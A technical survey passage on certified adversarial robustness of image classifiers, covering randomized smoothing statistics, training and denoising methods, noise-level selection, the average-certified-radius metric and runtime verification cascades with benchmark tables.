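For many inputs, 100,000 votes are far more than necessary. To check whether g is robust at a fixed radius r, it is enough to test whether the vote share is above Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5 and σ = 1 this threshold is 0.69, so an input with a share of 0.99 or 0.3 should need far fewer votes.

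Checking the confidence bound after every vote and stopping as soon as it passes the threshold is invalid, because each check adds another chance of error and the total error probability exceeds α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this with confidence sequences, which provide a new interval after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all these intervals contain the true share, so the system can stop after any vote.

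One way to build a confidence sequence is to compute a new interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. The interval after 2^k votes receives an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), which sums to α over all k ≥ 1.

The other construction uses a betting game. To test whether the share could be 0.69, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets all of it on each vote, divided between "candidate" and "other" in proportion to an estimate from the votes so far. A correct bet pays 1/0.69 times the stake on "candidate" or 1/0.31 times the stake on "other". If the true share is 0.69, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the wealth ever reaches 1,000 with probability at most 1/1,000. The test can therefore reject 0.69 at α = 0.001 once the wealth reaches 1,000. If every vote goes to the candidate, this takes only 25 votes.

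Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues. That method attempts certification with 100 votes, then 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000, with a quarter of the error probability allotted to each attempt. The table shows the average number of votes and average time per image on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
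| Four fixed stages | 1,976 (0.13 s) | 3,593 (0.23 s) | 4,623 (0.30 s) |
| Powers of two | 635 (0.05 s) | 2,557 (0.19 s) | 2,670 (0.21 s) |
| Betting | 531 (0.05 s) | 2,169 (0.17 s) | 2,130 (0.17 s) |

On average, betting used 46 to 188 times fewer votes than the usual 100,000, but an input whose share is close to the threshold can take far more than average. A running system therefore needs a limit on the number of votes, at which it abstains. The tests also show only whether the chosen radius can be certified, not the largest radius that the votes could support.

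When the system needs a radius rather than a yes or no, it can adapt the number of votes to the precision required. Chen and colleagues, as Voráček describes their method, first estimate the vote share roughly, then use that estimate to choose a sample size that should keep the loss of radius within a set tolerance. With a confidence sequence, the system can adapt the number of votes with a guarantee, by stopping once the interval is narrow enough. The betting method took 47,215 votes on average to reach a width of 0.02 and 199,771 to reach 0.01, so halving the width roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to the classifier's continuous scores to estimate the average gap between the top class and its closest rival.

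Voráček also improves the bound for a fixed number of votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative because its error probability is often below α, since a count of n votes can take only n + 1 values. A randomised version draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, which raises the error probability to exactly α. If all votes agree, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n).

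I would hesitate to use the randomised bound for individual certificates. When w falls below α, which happens once in a thousand runs, the bound for a unanimous vote reaches 1 and the certified radius becomes infinite. The average error rate still matches the stated level, but these errors are no longer small.

### Other norms, and the dimension barrier

The Neyman–Pearson argument works for any noise distribution. One ranks the possible noisy inputs by the ratio of their probabilities before and after the perturbation, then fills the worst region starting from the lowest ratio. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form that also covers discrete data. Voráček notes that uniform noise is a common choice for ℓ1 perturbations. Some noise distributions have so few possible values that the system can check them all, which makes the certificate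 deterministic.

The ℓ∞ norm is much harder for smoothing, because converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, where d is the number of input values. The converted radius can still be large enough when the images and the required radius are small. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reports 68.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The IBP-based networks described earlier reach 64% to 65%, although their certificates are deterministic and the smoothed networks could use additional training data. Smoothing does much worse at 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 14% even at 1.5.

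In 2020, Yang et al., Blum et al., and Kumar et al. showed under different assumptions that, for certificates that use only the vote shares, changing the noise distribution does not remove the factor √d.

A short calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation s in each of the d values. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every value up or down by ε. Suppose the base classifier adds up how far each value has moved in the attacker's chosen direction. The attack changes this sum by dε. Independent noise changes it by only about s√d, because the deviations mostly cancel. Correlated noise does not help. The mean square of the noise in the sum, averaged over all patterns of directions, is still ds², so the attacker can pick a pattern for which it is at most ds².

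This classifier returns A when the sum is below dε/2 and B otherwise. If ε = 6s/√d, the threshold is at least three standard deviations from the mean of the sum both before and after the attack. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that A receives at least 90% of the votes at x and at most 10% after the attack. A certifier that uses only the fact that A has 90% of the votes cannot rule out this base classifier, so it cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius of 6s/√d or more.

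For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a 90% vote share, s would have to be at least 2.0 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure most of the picture. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.29, while Gaussian noise needs 1.36. A better distribution might therefore reduce the noise needed on small images by a constant factor, but that factor does not grow with d.

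Higher resolution does not necessarily shrink the certified ℓ∞ radius because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images tolerate more noise. If an image grows from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels without gaining detail, averaging each block of 16 pixels divides the noise by 4, so σ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √d, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

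## Training for randomized smoothing

The sampling procedure can certify any base classifier, but the certified radius depends on how consistently the classifier labels noisy copies of the input. An ordinary network labels them inconsistently because it was trained only on clean images. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about σ√3,072 ≈ 28 from the original in ℓ2, while an 80% majority certifies a radius of only 0.42. On inputs that far from the training data, the network's predictions are spread over several classes or concentrated on a wrong one, so few of the certificates are useful, although they remain sound.

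### Training on noisy copies

The simplest remedy, which Cohen and colleagues used, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and minimises the usual cross-entropy. Write F(z) for the probability that the network gives the true class on input z. Averaged over the noise δ, this probability is E[F(x + δ)], and Jensen's inequality gives

−ln E[F(x + δ)] ≤ E[ −ln F(x + δ) ].

The left side is the loss of the averaged classifier, which is the loss that training should reduce. Gaussian training minimises the right side, which is an upper bound on that loss.

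SmoothAdv, the method of *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, adds adversarial training. It searches for a perturbed image x′ that maximises the left side, −ln E[F(x′ + δ)], because that is an attack on the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues had earlier suggested attacking the right side, E[−ln F(x′ + δ)], and found the attack ineffective. Suppose that, over two noisy copies of the image, one perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 0.4 on both, and another leaves it at 0.99 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The average probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, so the first perturbation does more damage to the smoothed classifier. An attack on the right side would choose the second perturbation (2.31 against 0.92), because one confident mistake dominates the average of the logarithms.

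In each training step, SmoothAdv draws up to eight noise vectors per image and uses PGD to perturb the image within an ℓ2 ball, using the gradient of the averaged probability. It then updates the weights on the perturbed image with the same noise vectors added. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

MACER, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2020, maximises the certified radius directly, without using adversarial attacks. A count of votes has no gradient, so MACER uses average class probabilities instead of vote shares in the radius formula. An image that the smoothed classifier misclassifies has no radius to enlarge, so the loss also includes an ordinary classification term.

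Consistency training, by Jeong and Shin, rewards agreement between noisy copies. If f(x + δ) is the network's list of class probabilities for one copy and f̂(x) is the average list over the copies, it adds

λ · E[ KL( f̂(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ] + η · H( f̂(x) )

to the classification loss. The first term is zero when all copies get the same probabilities. A network could achieve that by always answering "all classes equally likely", so the second term penalises the entropy H, which is largest for exactly that answer. For example, if two copies give the true class 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, the average is 0.7, the first term is 0.12λ and the second 0.61η.

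*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table gives each method's best certified accuracy, in per cent, over the three levels.

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
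| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 |

At radius 0.5 and above, all three methods beat Gaussian training, and at 2.0 they certify about three times as many images. At radius 0 they score 3 to 8 points lower than it. The three methods differ little at the larger radii, so training time is a reasonable way to choose between them, and consistency training is the fastest.

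The gains are smaller than the original papers suggest. The SmoothAdv paper reports an improvement from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, but the table shows one from 50% to 57%. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which Sun and colleagues trained on four noisy copies of each image at a time.

### Removing the noise before classifying

All these methods train a special network for each noise level. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and others introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier. The first denoisers were trained specifically for this use, and the combined classifiers lost a lot of accuracy.

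Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a published diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Such a model learns from images of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows. Smoothing produces x + σε instead. Multiplying that by √α_t gives exactly the form the model expects, provided that

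σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The system solves this for t once and uses that step for every noisy copy. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1.0 on the model's scale, and the matching step has α_t = 0.5. A radius computed on the model's scale has to be halved to convert it back to the 0 to 1 scale. Otherwise, the certified radius is twice what the proof supports.

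A diffusion model generates a picture in hundreds of steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, then mixes that estimate with the noisy image and some fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate and pass it to the classifier. This is much faster, which matters when a certificate needs 10,000 or more noisy copies. It is also more accurate, because the first estimate already uses all the information the noisy copy contains about the original, and later steps can only lose some of it or add false detail.

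Without any training, this combination reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0, using a classifier with 305 million parameters. The best earlier results in the comparison were 57.0% and 44.6%. At radius 3, the combination reached 13.1%, ten points below the best earlier method.

Part of the advantage comes from the classifier, which was trained on additional data. The CIFAR-10 comparison includes a SmoothAdv network that also used additional data. At radius 0.5, the two methods have nearly the same certified accuracy (63.0% with the diffusion model, 63.4% with SmoothAdv), and at 0.75 SmoothAdv leads by more than six percentage points. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised the diffusion method's certified accuracy at 0.5 to 65.5%.

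### Repairing the denoiser's mistakes

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ from real ones. If the model estimates the noise as ε̂ when it was really ε, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

so any error in the estimate grows in proportion to σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured this distance on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose steadily with the noise level. "Covariate shift" is the statistical name for inputs that follow a different distribution from the training data.

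Their remedy is to train the classifier on the worst mistakes instead of typical ones. For each training image, they add random noise, denoise the result and compute the classification loss. They then change the noise by one gradient step that raises this loss, denoise again, and train the classifier on the new image. The diffusion model stays fixed, which saves the computation of retraining it. This method finds a separate shift for each noisy copy of an image, whereas SmoothAdv applies the same shift to all of them.

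| Training of the classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond clean images | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 30 |
| Denoised images, random noise | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 39 |
| Denoised images, worst-case noise | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 test images and a small classifier. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so a gain of six points means six more images, and the standard error of each figure is about five points. Random noise brings most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Worst-case noise plausibly adds a further gain there, but the ImageNet experiment is too small to establish how large that gain is.

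Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, change the denoising instead. The standard method looks at the image once, through noise of level σ. Theirs looks many times through heavier noise, and the diffusion model uses each look to improve its picture before the next. Differential privacy supplies the accounting. Looks with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on reveal as much together as a single look at level σ, where

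1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Four looks at noise level 2, for example, are worth one look at level 1.

The process starts from pure noise and takes up to 20 steps. At each step, the model estimates a clean image, then the system blends in 80% or 90% of the real image and adds fresh noise to hide most of what this reveals. The system tracks how much of the budget 1/σ² each pixel has used, and stops using the real image once the budget runs out. The noise at each step depends on earlier results, but a theorem on "privacy filters" shows that the accounting remains valid as long as the total budget is fixed in advance, so the usual radius formula applies.

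Shpilevskiy and colleagues measured how often each method predicted correctly without abstaining on 250 ImageNet images. At σ = 1, one-shot denoising did best, with 62.0% against 61.2% for the best version of the new method. The new method did better at higher noise levels, with 46.8% against 38.4% at σ = 1.5 and 32.0% against 26.8% at σ = 2. Its best version at these levels takes five votes for every noisy copy. DensePure, an older method without guidance, also gains from five votes and reaches 45.6% and 31.2% at the same levels. Most of the improvement over one-shot denoising therefore seems to come from repeated denoising and voting, which multiply the computation.

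*DiffSmooth* (2023) aims to reduce computation by denoising once and then voting over several predictions for inputs around the denoised image. Shpilevskiy and colleagues warn that its guarantee needs much stronger assumptions.

### Choosing the noise level

Whatever the training method, σ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified radius. The table gives Sun and colleagues' certified accuracy results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise.

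| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

The zeros appear because sampling cannot certify a radius beyond 3.8σ. Increasing σ raises that limit, but the added noise also hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes overall.

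*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the certified radius for a single input first grows with σ and then shrinks. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier returns class A within a distance of 1 of it and class B beyond. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the certified radius is about 0.38 at σ = 0.1, where every copy is classified as A and only the number of copies limits the radius. The radius rises to 0.89 at σ = 0.25, then falls to 0.83 at σ = 0.5 and 0.46 at σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, most copies land outside the interval and A loses its majority. An input farther from the decision boundary would get its largest radius at a higher σ, so no single σ is best for every input.

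### Noise that depends on the input

The theorem assumes the same σ throughout the ball, so a system that picks the best σ for each input as it arrives can issue false certificates.

For example, let the base classifier return B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A everywhere else. At x = 0.6 with σ = 2, class A gets 81% of the votes, which gives a radius of 1.76. The ball of that radius around x contains 0, where the smoothed label with σ = 2 is also A. But if the selection rule picks σ = 0.1 at 0, nearly every vote there goes to B, so the label changes at a distance of 0.6, well inside the supposed radius.

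*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample of this kind and describes a workaround from earlier papers. After certifying an input, the system gives every later input in the ball around it the same label, and shrinks new balls that would overlap old ones. This restores consistency, but the system has to store every input, cannot process inputs in parallel, and may treat the same image differently depending on which inputs came before it.

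The dual method from the previous section avoids the memory by certifying the choice of σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues prove that σ need only be constant within the certified ball. Their proof applies the Lipschitz bound from the previous section only between points inside the ball. In the example, the network that selects σ switches levels somewhere between 0.6 and 0, so its own certificate must stop before 0, and the final radius is below 0.6.

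The selector chooses among the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its training labels come from certifying each training image at all three levels, with only 100 noisy copies, and recording the radii. The selector learns soft labels proportional to the exponential of each radius, so it is penalized little for confusing two levels that work about equally well. A good choice of σ is useful only if the selector can certify it, so a consistency term widens the selector's own certified radius. A final step fine-tunes the classifier at the chosen noise levels.

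The following table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. All results use diffusion denoising. The multiscale method, from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), selects the largest noise level that yields a certificate.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
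| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same networks | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The paper emphasises relative gains of 15.6% to 20% over Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1, which amount to about six percentage points at 0.5 and 0.75. With the same networks, however, the best fixed noise level beats the dual system at every radius in the table. After fine-tuning, the dual system still trails a fixed σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.25 and leads only at radii where that level can certify nothing. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned dual system beats Multiscale by 4.8 points at radius 0.5 and 7 points at radius 1, but trails it by 8.2 points at radius 2.

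A builder who needs to certify only one radius should therefore choose a fixed σ for it. Dual smoothing is worth considering when one system must handle both small and large radii. With 10,000 copies, dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ. Splitting the error probability between the two certificates reduces the radius by only about 0.001 at σ = 1 and an 80% share. On large data sets, training takes more computation than certification. Labelling the ImageNet training images with their best noise levels took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

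### What average certified radius rewards

Because there are several radii and noise levels to report, many researchers summarise a smoothed classifier in one number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. In 2024, Sun and colleagues surveyed ten papers from leading conferences that customised the base network and claimed the best results. Seven of them based that claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

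ACR can rank a useless classifier above an accurate one. On a two-class problem with equally common classes, a classifier that always predicts "cat" is right half the time. Its votes are always unanimous, so its certified radius is limited only by the number of noisy copies. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that gives the right class 90% of the votes on every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the lower ACR at 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher ACR at 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and above.

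The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹, which is nearly flat around one half and very steep near 1. Raising the vote share on an easy image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius. Raising the vote share on a hard image from 0 to 0.76 would add the same amount, and would also turn an error into a certified correct answer.

Training methods appear to have adapted to this. Under Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, gradients from easy images (those with a majority for the right class) are 0.45 times as large as gradients from hard ones. Under CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, they are 4.28 times as large. To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues modified Gaussian training to favour easy images. They discarded the hard images after a warm-up, sampled images with large radii more often, and searched for noise that still fools the network on easy ones. This gave the highest ACR on CIFAR-10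 at all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, ACR reached 0.760, compared with 0.757 for CAT-RS and 0.562 for Gaussian training, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

The criticism applies more to the measure than to the methods. Certified accuracy at large radii did rise, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and this benefits a user who needs a large radius. Ignoring hard images also does not always reduce certified accuracy. In their ablation at σ = 0.5, discarding these images with no other change raised certified accuracy at every radius. At σ = 1, the same step lowered it by almost five points at radius 0.

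Small differences in how ACR is defined also matter. Hedayatnia and colleagues report an ACR of 0.658 for their CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25. With their 10,000 noisy copies of each image, no radius at that noise level can exceed 0.80, and the network classifies 76.4% of the images correctly, so the average over the whole test set cannot exceed 0.61. The reported figure is consistent with an average over only the correctly classified images. Over all images, it would be about 0.50. An average that leaves out the errors is even easier to inflate, because a network can raise it by misclassifying the images it is least certain about.

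Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When the number of copies and α are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, which suits someone who has a radius in mind. When the sampling budget may change, they recommend publishing the distribution of the correct class's vote share, estimated with many copies. One network is better than another at a given σ only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, more of its images have a vote share above the threshold. Neither Gaussian nor consistency training passes that test at σ = 0.5, because Gaussian training is 4.6 points ahead at radius 0, the two are level at 0.25, and consistency training is 12.2 points ahead at 1.

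## Certifying each input while the system runs

A running system has to certify each input before it acts on the prediction, so it can't take weeks, as a builder can when certifying a test set. Certifying one input takes from a fraction of a millisecond to several hours, depending on the method and the network.

### What runs for each input

If a network's Lipschitz constant L is known, certifying an input takes one forward pass and a check that the network's margin exceeds √2 · L · ε. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that the margin check takes milliseconds per input and has been used on networks with billions of parameters.

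Bound propagation with IBP takes about twice as much arithmetic as a prediction, and with linear relaxation it takes more. Smoothing runs the base classifier on thousands of noisy copies of the input. A complete verifier searches through cases, and its running time varies enormously between inputs.

| What runs | Network | Hardware | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin comparison (GloRo) | CIFAR-10, eight layers | RTX 3080 graphics card | 0.04 ms |
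| Lipschitz bound recomputed around each input (BCP) | CIFAR-10, eight layers | RTX 3080 graphics card | 0.6 ms |
| Linear bounds | CIFAR-10, eight layers | Titan RTX graphics card | 0.25 s |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10, eight layers | RTX 3080 graphics card | 3.7 s |
| Smoothing with 100,000 copies | ImageNet classifier | graphics card from 2018 | 110 s |
| Exact mixed-integer solver | two small ReLU networks | eight processors | about 3.6 s |
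| Semidefinite relaxation | MNIST, one hidden layer of 500 neurons | six-core processor | 5.5 hours |

The four CIFAR-10 rows come from the GloRo experiments and give the average time per image over 10,000 test images. A graphics card processes many images at once, so an image that arrives alone takes longer than 0.04 milliseconds. Smoothing gains less from processing images together, because the noisy copies of one image already use the card's full capacity.

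*RRISE* (2026) estimates that one forward pass on a large colour image takes several milliseconds, so 100,000 passes in a row would take hundreds of seconds, which is too long for a car or a speech recogniser. Using fewer copies reduces the time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses 2,000 per ImageNet image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate, but each certified prediction still requires 2,000 times as many passes as an ordinary one.

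### Three checkers for one network

A system can combine a fast check that sometimes fails to answer with a slow one that always does. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* proposes running three checkers in a fixed order and stopping at the first definite answer:

1. An over-approximate check, such as a Lipschitz bound, can certify the input but cannot show that the network is not robust there.
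2. An attack, such as PGD, can find an adversarial example but cannot certify anything.
3. An exact check either certifies the input or finds an adversarial example.

Only the over-approximate check and the exact check issue certificates, and both are sound, so the cascade is sound. It raises an alarm only when the attack or the exact check has found an adversarial example, which the system can confirm by running the network on it. If the exact check always finishes, every alarm therefore means that the network is not robust at that input. The attack doesn't affect which inputs get a certificate, but it can make the exact check unnecessary.

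In the two-ReLU example, IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 on a margin whose true minimum is 0.5. IBP therefore cannot certify the input, the attack finds no adversarial example, and the exact check proves robustness after one split. If the constant in the margin were 0.4 instead of 1, the true minimum would be −0.1, and an attack would find an adversarial example by trying any x from 0 to 1.

All three checkers must examine the same function. A smoothing certificate, for instance, applies to the majority vote and does not certify the base network. Smoothing can also raise unnecessary alarms, because its radius is only a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's true robustness. Mangal and Păsăreanu nevertheless list it among the exact methods because a formula gives the radius.

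### How often the exact check ran

Mangal and Păsăreanu tested the cascade on two small networks they had trained with GloRo. One classifies MNIST digits and has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 ReLUs. The other predicts how alert a driver is from driving-simulator data, including the car's speed and lane position and the driver's eye movements and heart rate. It comes from SafeSCAD, a project on shared control of self-driving cars, and has hidden layers of 50, 100, 35 and 11 ReLUs. The over-approximate check was GloRo's Lipschitz bound, the attack was PGD, and the exact check was the Marabou verifier. The table gives percentages of test inputs.

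| Data | ℓ2 radius | Certified by Lipschitz bound | Broken by PGD | Settled by Marabou | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10,000 inputs) | 0.3 | 92.11 | 7.12 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| MNIST (10,000 inputs) | 1.58 | 45.02 | 49.52 | 5.28 | 0.18 |
| SafeSCAD (11,819 inputs) | 0.05 | 54.36 | 35.77 | 8.49 | 1.38 |
| SafeSCAD (11,819 inputs) | 0.15 | 42.19 | 45.68 | 10.90 | 1.23 |

Marabou had to examine between 0.77% and 12.13% of the inputs. Mangal and Păsăreanu conclude that a cascade rarely needs its exact check. Their conclusion is fair for MNIST at the smaller radius, but on the driver data at radius 0.15, about one input in eight reached Marabou. They do not report run times, so their results do not show whether the cascade was fast enough.

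Some inputs remained unresolved because Marabou accepts only linear constraints and so cannot represent an ℓ2 ball. Mangal and Păsăreanu therefore ran it on two boxes, the largest one inside the ball and the smallest one around it. An adversarial example in the inner box is also in the ball, and a proof for the outer box also holds for the ball. If Marabou finds neither, the input remains unresolved. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the outer box is 28 times as wide as the inner one. At radius 1.58, the outer box allows every pixel to take any brightness from 0 to 1, so Marabou could not have certified any image.

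The exact check almost never changed what the system would do. Over the 43,638 queries in all four rows, it produced about two proofs, both on the driver data at radius 0.05. For every other input it received, it either found an adversarial example or gave no answer, and in both cases the system uses its fallback. Even a perfect exact check could have certified only the unresolved inputs in addition, at most 19 on MNIST and about 308 on the driver data.

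These networks suited the fast check unusually well, because GloRo training tightens the same Lipschitz bound that the check uses. A network trained with MTL-IBP would benefit far more from an exact check, because much of its certified accuracy depends on a complete verifier.

On the driver data, the PGD attack missed nearly a fifth of the inputs that either it or Marabou showed to be non-robust. A stronger attack would probably have caught many of these before they were sent to the solver.

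### The expected time per input

Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times of the quick check, the attack and the exact check. Let q₁ be the share of inputs that the quick check leaves open, and q₂ the share still open after the attack. The expected time per input is

E[T] = t₁ + q₁ · t₂ + q₂ · t₃.

Suppose the quick check takes 5 milliseconds on every input, the attack takes 50 milliseconds on the 10% left open, and the exact check takes 60 seconds on the 2% that remain. The expected time is

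0.005 + 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 60 = 1.21 seconds,

and the exact check accounts for more than 99% of it. Doubling the speed of the quick check would save 2.5 milliseconds per input on average, whereas halving the share that reaches the exact check would save 600. Without the attack, the expected time would be about 6 seconds. Adding a check pays off when it takes less time than it saves later. Here, the attack takes 50 milliseconds and has an 80% chance of avoiding a minute of solving.

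Each average in the formula must cover only the inputs that reach that check. The exact check receives the hardest inputs, so averaging its time over a whole test set would probably give too low a figure. The expected time depends just as much on the shares. It rises to 7.3 seconds with the driver data's shares at radius 0.15 and the same three times.

An average also hides how much the time varies between inputs. In the example, 98% of inputs finish within 55 milliseconds and the rest take about a minute. If one input arrives each second, the exact check receives an average of 1.2 seconds of work per second, so a single solver falls steadily behind.

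### Deadlines

According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers struggle with deep networks because their running time is exponential. A running system therefore needs a deadline for the exact check, after which it treats the input as uncertified. The cascade stays sound because a timeout never produces a certificate, but it is no longer complete, since some inputs that time out may be robust.

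With a deadline of one second, the expected time in the example is at most 0.03 seconds and no input takes longer than 1.055 seconds. In return, up to 2% of inputs may cause an unnecessary alarm. A deadline also limits the damage from an attacker who sends only inputs that reach the solver, although the attacker can still force fallbacks.

The right deadline depends on the fallback. Waiting another second is worthwhile only if the chance of a proof in that second, multiplied by the loss from using the fallback, exceeds the loss from the delay. A login system might wait ten seconds before asking for a code, but a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres in one second. On the two case-study networks, where Marabou found about two proofs, this rule gives a very short deadline or no exact check. A system can also start a reversible fallback, such as slowing down, while the solver is running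 and cancel the fallback if the solver finds a proof.

If the solver's deadline is set in seconds, the same input can get a certificate on an idle machine and none on a busy one. Both outcomes are sound, but an engineer who wants to reproduce an alarm can limit the number of solver steps instead, which makes the outcome repeatable if the solver is deterministic. The system still needs a time limit to guarantee a response time.

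*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* aims to reduce total verification time by analysing inputs in groups. This suits an audit of a test set better than a live system, where the first input would have to wait for the others.

### A cascade of relaxations

Cascading Robustness Verification (CRV), which Maleki, Adibi and colleagues proposed in February 2026, applies the same idea to incomplete verifiers. It runs the linear bounds of Wong and Kolter on each input, then runs a semidefinite relaxation from 2018 if those bounds fail to certify it. Both methods are sound, so CRV is too, and it certifies every input that either method certifies. CRV runs no attack or exact check, so it cannot determine whether an uncertified input is robust.

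A stepwise version also splits up the semidefinite stage. It first solves the relaxation without some of the constraints and adds them back only if the proof fails. A faster variant skips steps that barely improve the bound on a sample of inputs.

Maleki and colleagues tested CRV on two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Network A was trained with a semidefinite bound in its loss and network B with linear bounds. The table gives the share of images certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and the average time per image.

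| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds alone | 42%, time not reported | 82%, time not reported |
| Semidefinite relaxation alone | 88%, 329 min | 88%, 329 min |
| CRV | 88%, 191 min | 88%, 59 min |
| CRV, stepwise | 88%, 134 min | 88%, 42 min |
| CRV, fast stepwise | 88%, 111 min | 88%, 35 min |

The paper reports time savings of up to about 90%. The largest is on network B, where the average time falls from 329 to 35 minutes, which is still too long for a live system. Most of that saving comes from the linear bounds, which already certify 82% of the images on that network.

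The times look calculated rather than measured. On network A the linear bounds leave 58% of the images undecided, and 58% of 329 minutes is 191 minutes. On network B they leave 18% undecided, which gives 59 minutes. The other three radii in the paper follow the same pattern. This calculation ignores the time for the linear bounds, which is probably small. It also assumes that the undecided images take as long as the average image, although they may be harder than most.

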